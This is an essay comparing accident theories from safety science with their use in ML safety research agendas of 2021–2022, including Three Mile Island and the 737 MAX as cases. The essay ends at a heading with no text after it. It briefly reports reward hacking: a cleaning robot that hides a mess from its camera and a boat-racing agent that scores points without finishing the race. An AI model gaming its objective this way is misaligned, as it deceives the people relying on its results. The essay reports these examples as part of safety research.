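# Safety-science ideas in machine-learning safety courses and research agendas, 2021–2022

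## What did safety science know about accidents that machine learning did not?

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in high-risk technologies and organisations, and how to prevent them. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists developed it over decades, largely from investigations of aircraft, ships, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. In 2021 and 2022, some researchers in machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data, began to borrow from it. These researchers, centred on Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote research agendas and a university-style course that introduced ML students to several of the accident models below. Those models come from schools that disagree, sometimes sharply, and their disagreements are easy to see when each school explains the same accident.

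### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania, was running at 97 per cent power. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the President's Commission that investigated the accident, describes what happened next almost second by second. At 36 seconds past four in the morning, a pump that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Without this water there would soon be no steam, so the safety system shut down the turbine two seconds later.

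The reactor shut down as well, but pressure in its cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out as steam, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed the valve had shut.

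The operators had no direct way to measure the water around the reactor core. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for a gauge. They relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the circuit, and took a high level there to mean that water covered the core. They wanted to keep emergency water from filling the pressuriser completely, so they reduced the flow. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. Water no longer covered the core, which overheated and partly melted. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, and the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Little radioactivity was released. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest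 X-ray.

### Root causes and Swiss cheese

The most familiar way to explain an accident is to put the events in order, each causing the next, and look for a root cause, the event whose removal would have prevented the ones after it. Engineers reason similarly before anything has gone wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components, the ways each can fail, and how each failure would affect the whole system. At Three Mile Island, the sequence has two obvious candidates for the root cause, the valve that stuck open and the operators' decision to throttle the emergency water. The accident would have stayed minor if either the valve had closed or the operators had left the injection pumps alone.

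Which cause investigators name therefore depends on where they stop looking, and they have often stopped at the operators. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, explains that blaming operators is attractive because the company can then train operators better and leave the plant as it is. Yet these operators did what they had been trained to do, and the designers themselves had not realized that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings. The entry also points out that many investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, without examining plants that had both and ran without trouble. Doing so might show that some unnoticed condition C was important.

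*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a further reason for distrust. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades working on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, observed that accident reviews often list human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. But people at work practically never follow instructions exactly, because the instructions' writers could not foresee every local circumstance and usually had one task in mind, while workers have several. Civil servants can even strike by following their rules exactly. An investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule after almost any accident.

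The British psychologist James Reason replaced the chain with the Swiss cheese model, in which the defences of a hazardous system stand one behind another like slices of cheese with holes in them. A fault that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes that pilots or operators make on the day of the accident. Reason drew attention to the others, the latent failures that designers, managers and maintenance planners create, which can remain in a system for years. The bow-tie diagram has a similar layout, with a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its possible consequences and the barriers that limit them on the right.

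The slices at Three Mile Island were the valve's closing mechanism, the panel light, a backup valve that could have sealed the leak, the emergency water, and the operators' training. Some of the holes were old. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had thought most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing. A root-cause analysis that ended with the valve would have missed this history.

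The Swiss cheese model does not explain why the holes are where they are, or why several should grow at once. Rasmussen partly explained this. When a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one has no visible effect, so the people who caused it learn nothing from it. He argued that the defences are therefore likely to degrade systematically over time if cost pressure dominates. This seriously limits calculations based on the model, because the layers give much less protection when one pressure is weakening all of them.

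### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow prepared a paper on the organisational side of the Three Mile Island accident for the President's Commission, and he named his theory in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). According to a library abstract of his 1984 book, *Normal accidents*, he had found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he set out to create one.

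The theory rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. It grows when parts sit close together, share a common point of failure, serve several purposes at once, or can be monitored only through indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, whereas an assembly line is linear, because a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, there is only one way to reach the goal, and any spare capacity has to be designed in beforehand. *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without complexity, and a university as an example of complexity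 without tight coupling, since somebody can always stand in for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision.

Where both properties are present, Perrow expects what he calls a normal accident, or system accident. Two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer anticipated, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before the operators can make sense of what they see. His model case is Three Mile Island, where he counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow calls such accidents normal because the possibility comes with the design and trying harder will not remove it, not because they are frequent.

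Adding safety devices also adds parts and new interactions, so redundancy can make a system less safe. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Perrow also saw no clear way to organise the people who run systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central command, because responses must be fast and only those in charge see the whole system, but complexity calls for giving discretion to operators, who can sometimes work out an odd combination of small faults. Where a system had enough potential to kill, he recommended abandoning it, scaling it back sharply, or redesigning it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

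The theory explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. According to the same encyclopedia entry, none of the great accidents that followed the book's publication, including Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, was truly a system accident. In each, designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. The entry attributes such accidents to production pressure, self-interested investigations and the ease with which companies shift the costs of risk onto the public. These factors belong to the wider sociotechnical system, which includes the technology, the people and organisations that build and run it, and the rules and pressures they work under. Although the factors are systemic, complexity and coupling are not needed to explain them.

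### Leveson's controllers, constraints and feedback

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the study of accidents from software. In the journal paper that introduced her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), she wrote that most accident models assume accidents come from an uncontrolled release of energy. Computers had brought a different danger, because lost or incorrect information can also lead to physical and financial losses. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control.

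*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest comparison of STAMP with its rivals. It begins with safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold for the system to avoid hazardous states. For example, air traffic control must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and power must never be on while the access door to the high-power source is open. Controllers, which may be people or machines, enforce the constraints by acting on the process below them, and they learn through feedback whether their actions worked. Each controller also needs a process model, a representation of the process's current state. Many accidents happen because this model no longer matches the actual state of the process.

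Three Mile Island fits these terms closely. The constraint was that water must cover the hot core. The operators' feedback came from a light that registered electric power and a gauge on the wrong tank, so they formed a process model in which the valve was shut and the vessel was full. Cutting back the emergency water was sensible under that model, but it violated the constraint. A root-cause analysis might have ended with the operators' error, but this analysis starts there and moves up a level. It asks which constraints the people who designed the panel, wrote the training and licensed the plant had to enforce, and what they knew about conditions at the levels below them.

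STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, turns the STAMP model into a procedure for use before an accident. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the possibilities: a controller may fail to act when safety requires it, take an unsafe action, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. The analysts then look for scenarios that could cause each of these, such as a missing sensor or an outdated process model. Leveson uses "hazard" more strictly than the everyday sense of a source of danger. She defines it as a state of the system that would lead to an accident under the worst outside conditions, because designers have some control over the system's state but often none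 over conditions such as the weather. STPA takes time to learn. The reading list that MIT OpenCourseWare publishes for Leveson's course gives it four of 26 sessions, after two on traditional hazard analysis and several on accident causes and STAMP.

The model depends on a distinction between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson and her co-authors argue that neither implies the other, and their best example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut the engines down. The spacecraft fell to the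 surface. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications, and the fault lay in an interaction that the designers had not accounted for.

Reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant can reliably make its product every day while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never runs is safe despite being unreliable. Leveson and colleagues note that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. They also call it meaningless to speak of the safety of a single valve. Engineers can measure how reliably the valve opens, but whether opening it is safe depends on the rest of the plant.

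Redundancy protects against the random failure of a part, but not against a design mistake that the spare shares. The joints of the space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and in 1986 the failure of the first caused the second to fail. Managers had accepted a launch in cold weather partly because there was a second seal. Leveson and Perrow agree on this point. Leveson and her colleagues add that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer, and that removing the hazard, decoupling the parts or simplifying the design usually works better and costs less.

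### Rasmussen's hierarchy and the drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen proposed that control runs from the machine up to the state before the idea became part of STAMP. His diagram of risk management goes from government down through regulators and industry associations, the company, its management and its staff to the hazardous work itself. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down, with each level interpreting them for the one below, and reports of incidents and operations pass up. A different academic discipline studies each level, from law and political science down to engineering, and Rasmussen complained that hardly anybody studied how the levels interact. Technology also changes faster than management, and management faster than legislation.

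Rasmussen's other lasting idea concerns what people do with the freedom that rules leave them. He imagined everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. People try small variations in how they do things, which he compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But the variations drift in one direction, because managers press for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job. These pressures move work away from the first two edges and towards the third, which is harder to see than the others until somebody has crossed it.

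Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the business had dealt separately with the ship's design, the berths, overloaded trucks, passenger numbers and the timetable. Each decision made sense locally, but nobody was in a position to see how they combined. Rasmussen argued that the conditions for an accident already existed when a crew member made a mistake, and that if that mistake had not triggered it, another act would have done so later. Three Mile Island has a somewhat similar history. According to *Accidents, Normal*, American power companies took a reactor design from the nuclear navy, where it was smaller and safer, and enlarged it to an unsafe size to gain economies of scale.

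A wider safety margin, the obvious remedy for drift toward unsafe operation, tends to disappear as people adapt to it. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. However, he drew his evidence for drift mostly from records of disasters. Cost pressure is nearly universal in business, so an investigator who looks for it behind an accident will find it. Showing that drift causes accidents would also require evidence from firms that came under the same pressure and did not drift, or drifted and came to no harm.

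### High reliability organisations and safety culture

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied how people ran air traffic control, electricity grids and the flight decks of aircraft carriers for long periods with so few catastrophes, despite the hazards. These "high reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, shared technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority for safety, close attention to problems and a habit of learning. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a co-author later described the state of mind of people in such organisations, who are preoccupied with failure and reluctant to simplify. They stay alert to what is happening in operations and invest in the ability to recover. They also defer to whoever knows the work best, regardless of rank, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

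These researchers also valued redundancy, in people as much as in machines. On the aircraft carriers they studied, at least three people shared responsibility for setting the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversaw them.

Much of what they described is called safety culture, the shared attitudes and beliefs about safety among those who build and run a system. The term spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and has had many definitions. It covers whether people report their own mistakes, whether they believe a manager who says that safety comes first, and what they do when following a rule would mean missing a deadline. Management slogans are poor evidence of it. Leveson and colleagues recount that before the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to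 the deadline for completing the International Space Station, which undercut what managers were saying about safety. In Rasmussen's scheme, a safety campaign counters the pressure to reduce cost and effort. It works only while somebody keeps it up, so the work of maintaining a good safety culture never ends. In STAMP, culture is one way an organisation controls behaviour, alongside procedures and direct orders, and an analyst can examine it in the same way as the others.

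### Are accidents inevitable?

Perrow holds that some accidents are inevitable in some systems, while the high-reliability researchers hold that an organisation with the right habits can avoid them. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, which includes many alarming near misses but no accidental detonation. *Accidents, Normal* reports that he found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and her co-authors admired his collection of cases but doubted that it could decide between the theories, since the near misses could be evidence of either luck or robust defences.

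The critics themselves object that Perrow's chart sorts whole industries, and sorts them badly. It puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet commercial flying has a remarkably low accident rate. It ranks mining low, although mining has always been dangerous. It shows spacecraft as tightly coupled, although their designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular. The critics conclude that engineers choose how complex and how coupled a design will be, so no industry is inherently bound to have accidents.

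The circularity is a weakness in Perrow's theory. The accident rates are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because he expected system accidents to be rare and far outnumbered by ordinary component failures. A high death toll in mines is also little evidence about whether nuclear plants can suffer system accidents. The part of his theory that survives is that complexity and coupling make a system harder to analyse, test and manage in a crisis, which Leveson and her colleagues also accept.

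I think Leveson and colleagues have a stronger case against the high-reliability school, because the problem is how its researchers chose their examples.

The high-reliability researchers picked organisations with good safety records and described what they did, which cannot show that the practices produced the records. The organisations were also unusual. La Porte and a co-author wrote that members of these organisations had nearly full knowledge of the technical side of operations and that their processes were relatively stable. Most hazardous industries have neither advantage. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and its designers had deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft, so it could not refute Perrow. The aircraft carriers were studied in peacetime, when a commander can cancel flying in bad weather without much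 loss and safety seldom competes with another goal.

The sailor's right to abort a landing is a special case too. It covers only the decision to abort, which is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is mostly empty. At a crowded airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. Neither the pilot nor the individual controller has the information to prevent them, so somebody has to redesign the procedures for the whole airport.

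The critics found only one organisation where safety truly came first, SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. In 45 years, no submarine in the programme had been lost through hull failure. But SUBSAFE has a narrow task, a strict chain of command and no competitors, so a company with products to sell could not simply copy it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

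STAMP has faced less criticism in this debate, partly because its own advocates were conducting it. Leveson and her colleagues support the method with a list of applications, including missile defence, outpatient surgery and NASA's plans for returning to the Moon. In the NASA study, their model indicated that trying to speed up development would improve the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because of the extra rework, and would badly harm the safety of the design. Managers found this surprising and persuasive, but it is the output of a simulation. A list of successful applications chosen by a method's own advocates also has some of the weakness that Leveson and her colleagues found in the high-reliability studies. The list is evidence that analysts can use STAMP on large organisations, but not that those organisations went on to have fewer accidents than others that relied on older methods.

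### AI safety before 2021

Little of this had reached research on the safety of artificial intelligence. The field's best-known agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective didn't mention vases, or hide a mess from its own camera to earn the reward for a clean room. It might also try a dangerous experiment while learning, meet a building unlike the ones it had trained in, or pursue a goal that people could not practically check often enough. These are real design problems, and researchers could work on them with the tools they had. But in each case the fault lies mainly in a single learning agent's objective, training or data, and the paper hardly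 considers the company that built the robot or any deadline it faced. Dobbe later cited the paper as typical of work that concentrated on the internal technical parts of AI systems, and contrasted it with the case of software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust such a model to meet a measure of fairness, but if the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will become the data for the next model.

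## What did the research agendas of 2021 and 2022 take from safety science?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) draws on safety science mainly to argue that ML researchers should start work on safety at once, and to explain why people who run ML systems will need better ways of noticing trouble. It names Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and *Challenger* in one sentence, as evidence that safety engineering is hard for powerful technologies, but analyses none of them. The paper revises and extends the list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published five years earlier, and unlike that paper gives some space to the world outside the learning system. It defines ML safety research as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, severe ones.

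### Four areas of research

Robustness research aims to build systems that withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and then to one another, reportedly wiping out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Self-driving cars encounter milder surprises, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

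Monitoring research helps people notice hazards. A monitoring tool might flag unfamiliar inputs, or search a model for abilities that its makers did not expect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had set out to teach it. Alignment research concerns the objectives that systems pursue. An agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race. The remaining area, systemic safety, applies ML to hazards in the setting where people use ML systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by political and military leaders.

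The clearest borrowing is in the pages on monitoring, where Hendrycks and colleagues write that powerful ML systems will demand the kind of caution found in nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and that high reliability organisations may one day run them. Their source on the success of such organisations is *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, a 2018 paper in a computer science journal by Thomas Dietterich, an ML researcher at Oregon State University. Dietterich had already written two papers with Hendrycks, and he commented on a draft of this one. The idea may well have reached them through a colleague in their own field rather than through the sociologists who had spent time on the carriers.

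The paper also cites a chapter from Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*. The chapter covers preoccupation with failure, only one of the five habits that they ascribe to high reliability organisations. The paper applies this habit to anomaly detectors, which should catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, because operators who hear too many false alarms stop paying attention. People in high reliability organisations also want to know how an anomaly arose, so the paper suggests work on detectors that trace an anomaly's origin and separate nuisances from real dangers.

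These are sensible research problems. But a detector is of little use if the staff who hear the alarm have no authority to stop the system, and research on detectors will not give them that authority. There is also a conflict within the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues elsewhere describe ML systems as networks of inscrutable weights without separate modules, liable to acquire new abilities as they grow. A company running such a system would lack the stable processes and near-complete technical knowledge that La Porte described.

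### Is it true that most safety decisions come early?

Hendrycks and colleagues begin the paper's argument for urgency with an estimate that about 75 per cent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety occur early in development. Later safety work has limited effect, they write, because unsafe choices are by then embedded in the design. They credit the estimate to *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, and also cite Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), her book-length account of STAMP.

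The claim belongs to a tradition called system safety, which grew out of American missile programmes. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, recounts that in the 1950s each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and nobody had the specific job of making the whole system safe. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. The air force had typically blamed pilots for its accidents, but missiles have no pilots, and investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management. The later Minuteman missile was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. Engineers in this tradition try to remove hazards during design, since adding protective equipment afterwards usually costs more and works less well.

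Leveson writes that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made during concept development, requirements definition and architectural design, but she names no source. The ML researchers do not explain how Frola and Miller reached 75 per cent either. Measuring such a share would require listing the decisions in a project, judging which were critical and dating each one, and the result would depend heavily on what counted as a single decision. Miller's opinion carries weight because he was one of the aerospace engineers who created system safety, and Leveson dedicates her book partly to him, but he was also an advocate for the discipline. The estimate is better evidence that experienced engineers believed most of the important choices came early than it is of any particular percentage.

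*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) repeats the number with more confidence. It describes the 1984 report as combining findings from several technologies, although the report's title mentions only aircraft.

A bigger problem is that "early" means different things in the two arguments. Leveson is writing about the stages of one engineering project, such as a spacecraft. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the idea to a whole technology that was already decades old and widely used, so their "early" has to mean before powerful systems were built. A proportion estimated for projects may not hold for the history of a field. Unlike the builder of a finished aircraft, a company that abandons one model and trains another can revisit many of its decisions.

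The paper's comparison with the Internet supports its wider claim better than the percentage does. The Internet's designers built it for academics without planning for safety or security, and its defences are still incomplete after decades of patches. The paper also argues that an early start gives other people time to find flaws in safety methods. Its example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the flaw. However, researchers who start early may solve problems that later systems do not have. The paper acknowledges this risk near the end, noting that the field has already discarded some of the safety problems it once proposed.

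Hendrycks and colleagues add that ML researchers cannot simply adopt existing engineering practice. They argue that methods for electromechanical hardware, such as failure mode and effects analysis, did not carry over to software, so nobody should expect software methods to carry over to ML. Leveson makes the same point about hardware methods in her book, where she describes watching engineers struggle for twenty years, with little success, to apply them to systems full of software. She developed STPA in response. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a list of research problems and do not consider whether STPA would work on a system that learns.

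### Boeing and the pressure to compete

Good timing and good methods won't help much if a company is in too great a hurry to use them. The authors give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. They write that Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with its competitors, took shortcuts on safety and pressured inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The authors expect similar pressure on companies that develop ML and on their regulators, who may fear that foreign rivals will build better systems. They point out that strong safety rules nearly always come only after a catastrophe.

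This is close to Rasmussen's account of cost pressure, and to his example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Hendrycks and colleagues do not cite him. Here they cite documents on the 737 MAX itself, including a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, so they could easily have reached the same conclusion without any theory of accidents. They also describe a short chain of causes in which competition leads to shortcuts and the crashes follow as "a direct result". Rasmussen would have wanted to know what people at each level of the business and the regulator could see when they made their decisions.

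The paper's remedy is a larger community of safety researchers. If researchers make safety features cheaper, companies will have less reason to leave them out, and regulators can set higher standards when workable solutions already exist. This is plausible, but the 737 MAX illustrates the problem better than it supports the remedy. Civil aviation had a long history of safety research, experienced regulators and many ready-made solutions, and by the paper's own account Boeing cut corners anyway. More research would help a company that wanted to build a safe product and could not afford to, but it would do less for one whose managers had reasons to overrule their engineers.

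The paper's conclusion turns from companies to the profession. It observes that nobody asks engineers for "safe bridges", because people assume that a bridge will be safe and engineers treat safety as part of designing one. It calls on the ML community to create a culture of safety in the same sense. Safety scientists usually apply the term to the people who build and operate a particular system, but the paper applies it to the standards of a research field. Academics can influence those standards through what they publish and teach, but a field with high standards may still contain companies where nobody dares to report a fault.

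### Four levels of risk from the Department of Defense

In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks into four levels. ML system risks concern whether an individual system works reliably. Operational risks concern whether an organisation can run it safely. Institutional and societal risks concern whether society, or the institutions that control ML, can act in an informed and prudent way. Future risks cover all of these over the medium and long term.

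The paper adapts its scheme from the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of 2001, replacing the department's category of personnel management with risks from ML systems. It keeps some of the military language. The strategy it sketches for the field begins with "force management", which here means training and keeping people who can put safety measures into advanced systems and operate them safely.

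The levels look somewhat like Rasmussen's hierarchy, but he was interested in how the levels interact, whereas the agenda uses its levels as columns in a table. The rows are 12 research problems, and a tick shows where progress on a problem would directly reduce a risk. According to the table, nine of the 12 would reduce risks from individual ML systems, eight would reduce operational risks, and only five would reduce institutional and societal risks, while all 12 would help in the future.

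So the paper recognises that an organisation can be a source of danger. But every row in the table is a problem for ML researchers, and the remedies for operational risk include better anomaly detectors and models with better-calibrated confidence. The table has no row for staffing, incident reporting or the independence of inspectors, although the paper had just attributed the Boeing disaster partly to pressure on inspectors.

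### Why systemic safety suited ML readers

The section on systemic safety begins with an idea Leveson would accept, that the safety of an ML system depends on its surroundings. Its example is nuclear weapons, which were a reliable technology, yet misunderstandings and political turbulence during the Cold War brought humanity close to catastrophe several times. This is Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety, or close to it, but the passage does not mention her.

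The specific proposals are much narrower. For cybersecurity, they include using ML to detect intruders, find weaknesses in code and eventually write the patches. This matters for ML itself because an attacker who breaks into ordinary software may gain control of the ML system running alongside it. For better decisions, the proposals include programs that forecast political and military events and others that remind leaders of facts they have overlooked. Researchers could test a forecasting program on important past events, giving it only data from before each event.

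The authors say that policy and governance work will be essential and that there are limits to treating social problems as technical ones, but they keep to empirical ML research because "we expect most readers are technical ML researchers". Of the 12 problems they rate, only ML for cybersecurity gets the highest mark for both neglect and tractability. By their definitions, this means it has few papers at the leading conferences and offers obvious easy gains.

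Limiting systemic safety to problems where ML can be applied was a reasonable way to reach ML researchers. A doctoral student can collect examples of malicious code, train a detector and publish an accuracy score within a year. The same student cannot experiment on an AI company's promotion policy, would probably not get permission to observe it, and would struggle to publish the results at an ML conference. But this choice excludes any problem to which nobody can see how to apply ML. The paper describes its list as incomplete and mentions tools for auditing companies as a possible addition, which would bring the area closer to regulation, though still through software.

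### A guide to analysing existential risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika published their guide in June 2022. Mazeika, then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had worked with Hendrycks on anomaly detection. They wrote that much AI safety research aims to reduce existential risk, or x-risk, but that the literature lacked a grounded discussion of risk and relied on "inchoate hazard analysis". The guide was meant for researchers new to the subject and anyone judging whether a piece of research was likely to help. It first covers how engineers make existing systems safer, then how research done today might affect future systems, and then how to avoid capabilities externalities, the side effects of safety research that make AI more capable in general. An appendix contains the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers.

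Hendrycks and Mazeika give safety science far more space than the previous year's agenda did, and they use it to challenge the demand that every safety project show a direct link to preventing some failure. They argue that this demand assumes accidents have a root cause at the start of a simple chain. Accidents in complex systems come from many interacting factors, including feedback loops and remote causes, so research may reduce risk by improving one of those factors even if it fixes no particular failure.

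Leveson and Perrow had used similar reasoning against accident investigators who looked no further than the operator's mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it to the evaluation of research, where it is somewhat weaker. An investigator can use records and witnesses to check a claim that management contributed to an accident. Nobody can check in that way whether a paper on anomaly detection has made a future catastrophe less likely, and almost any researcher could claim some indirect benefit to safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly guard against this in the guide by asking researchers to measure whether their method also improves general capabilities, for example by reporting accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images, beside the safety score. This would expose one kind of harm but would not show that the indirect benefit was real.

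Some of the borrowed ideas also fit together badly. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the concepts they review have enabled dozens of industries to run hazardous systems without catastrophes, citing Leveson's book and Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, but Perrow held that accidents were inevitable in some systems. The guide lists redundancy first among its safe design principles and soon afterwards cites the 2009 article in which Leveson and her co-authors criticise redundancy. It also cites her book for the definition of a hazard as a source of danger, although she uses the word more strictly.

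A student who read only this short guide would think safety science is settled, and would not learn that Leveson wrote the 2009 article largely to argue against the other authors on the list. A guide for newcomers has to simplify, and these simplifications don't make its practical advice wrong. For instance, it accurately describes Perrow's preference for loose coupling.

### "Systemic" in two senses

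The guide also uses "systemic" in a second sense, in which Hendrycks and Mazeika define a systemic hazard as one that comes from the broader sociotechnical system, or from social factors such as safety culture and management. Under the heading "Systemic Factors", they discuss incentives, competition, rules and regulations, the safety team's resources, and the culture of the people who build a system.

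Safety engineers use the word "systemic" in this sense. Leveson criticises accident models in one section of her book for discounting systemic factors, but the idea is older than the book. In her article on system safety, she quotes Jerome Lederer, who directed safety for NASA's crewed flights. Lederer wrote in 1968 that the discipline had to cover non-technical matters that nobody could ignore, including the motivation of designers, the attitudes of top management, relations between industry and government, the effect of the legal system on accident investigations, and public sentiment.

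The same guide, however, keeps systemic safety as the name of a research area, and its contents have hardly changed. It covers ML for cyberdefence, ML to improve the judgement of political leaders, and a new item, AI systems that cooperate well with people and with one another. Despite the name, most of this research doesn't deal with systemic factors. A better malware detector, for example, leaves a company's incentives as they were, and the guide excludes policy work from its scope.

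The two senses overlap on one subject, the quality of leaders' judgement, which is one of the systemic factors and something systemic safety aims to improve. But the discussion of systemic factors is about how well an organisation and its leaders think, while the research proposal is mostly about forecasting tools for heads of government in a crisis.

The guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika did add social factors to the levels of risk. Its examples of operational risk include competitive pressure and a lack of safety culture, whereas the 2021 agenda defined this level in terms of organisations but listed technical problems under it. The guide also reduced the four levels to three by dropping the separate one for the future.

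### Whom the researchers cited

The reference lists show how much the reading had changed between the two papers. Roughly seven of the 210 references in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* concern accidents, safety engineering or operator behaviour, not counting reports on particular accidents. They are Leveson's book, a work by Frola and Miller, one by Dietterich, the chapter from *Managing the Unexpected*, a manual on failure mode and effects analysis, a review of alarm fatigue in hospitals, and an article on how people take more risks when they feel protected. The paper does not cite Perrow or Rasmussen. It also does not cite Reason, although it includes a Swiss cheese diagram.

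The 2022 guide has only 68 references, about eight of them from safety science. Three are by Leveson: her book, the 2009 article and a workshop presentation that introduces STAMP. Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite Perrow, Frola and Miller (again), a 1996 article by La Porte, and *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short paper by the physician Richard Cook, who doubted that complex accidents have a root cause. The last is by Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who argued that the best way to prevent a leak is to keep less dangerous material on site. Dietterich's paper on organisations and the chapter by Weick and Sutcliffe no longer appear, and Rasmussen and Reason are still absent.

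In 2021 Leveson's book supported one sentence about early decisions. A year later her work supported the definition of a hazard, the view of safety as an emergent property of a whole system, the criticism of root causes, the importance of safety culture and a diagram. This change in how her work was used is more informative than citation counts, because authors cite books they have barely opened and leave out others that shaped their thinking.

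### Did Rasmussen arrive through Leveson?

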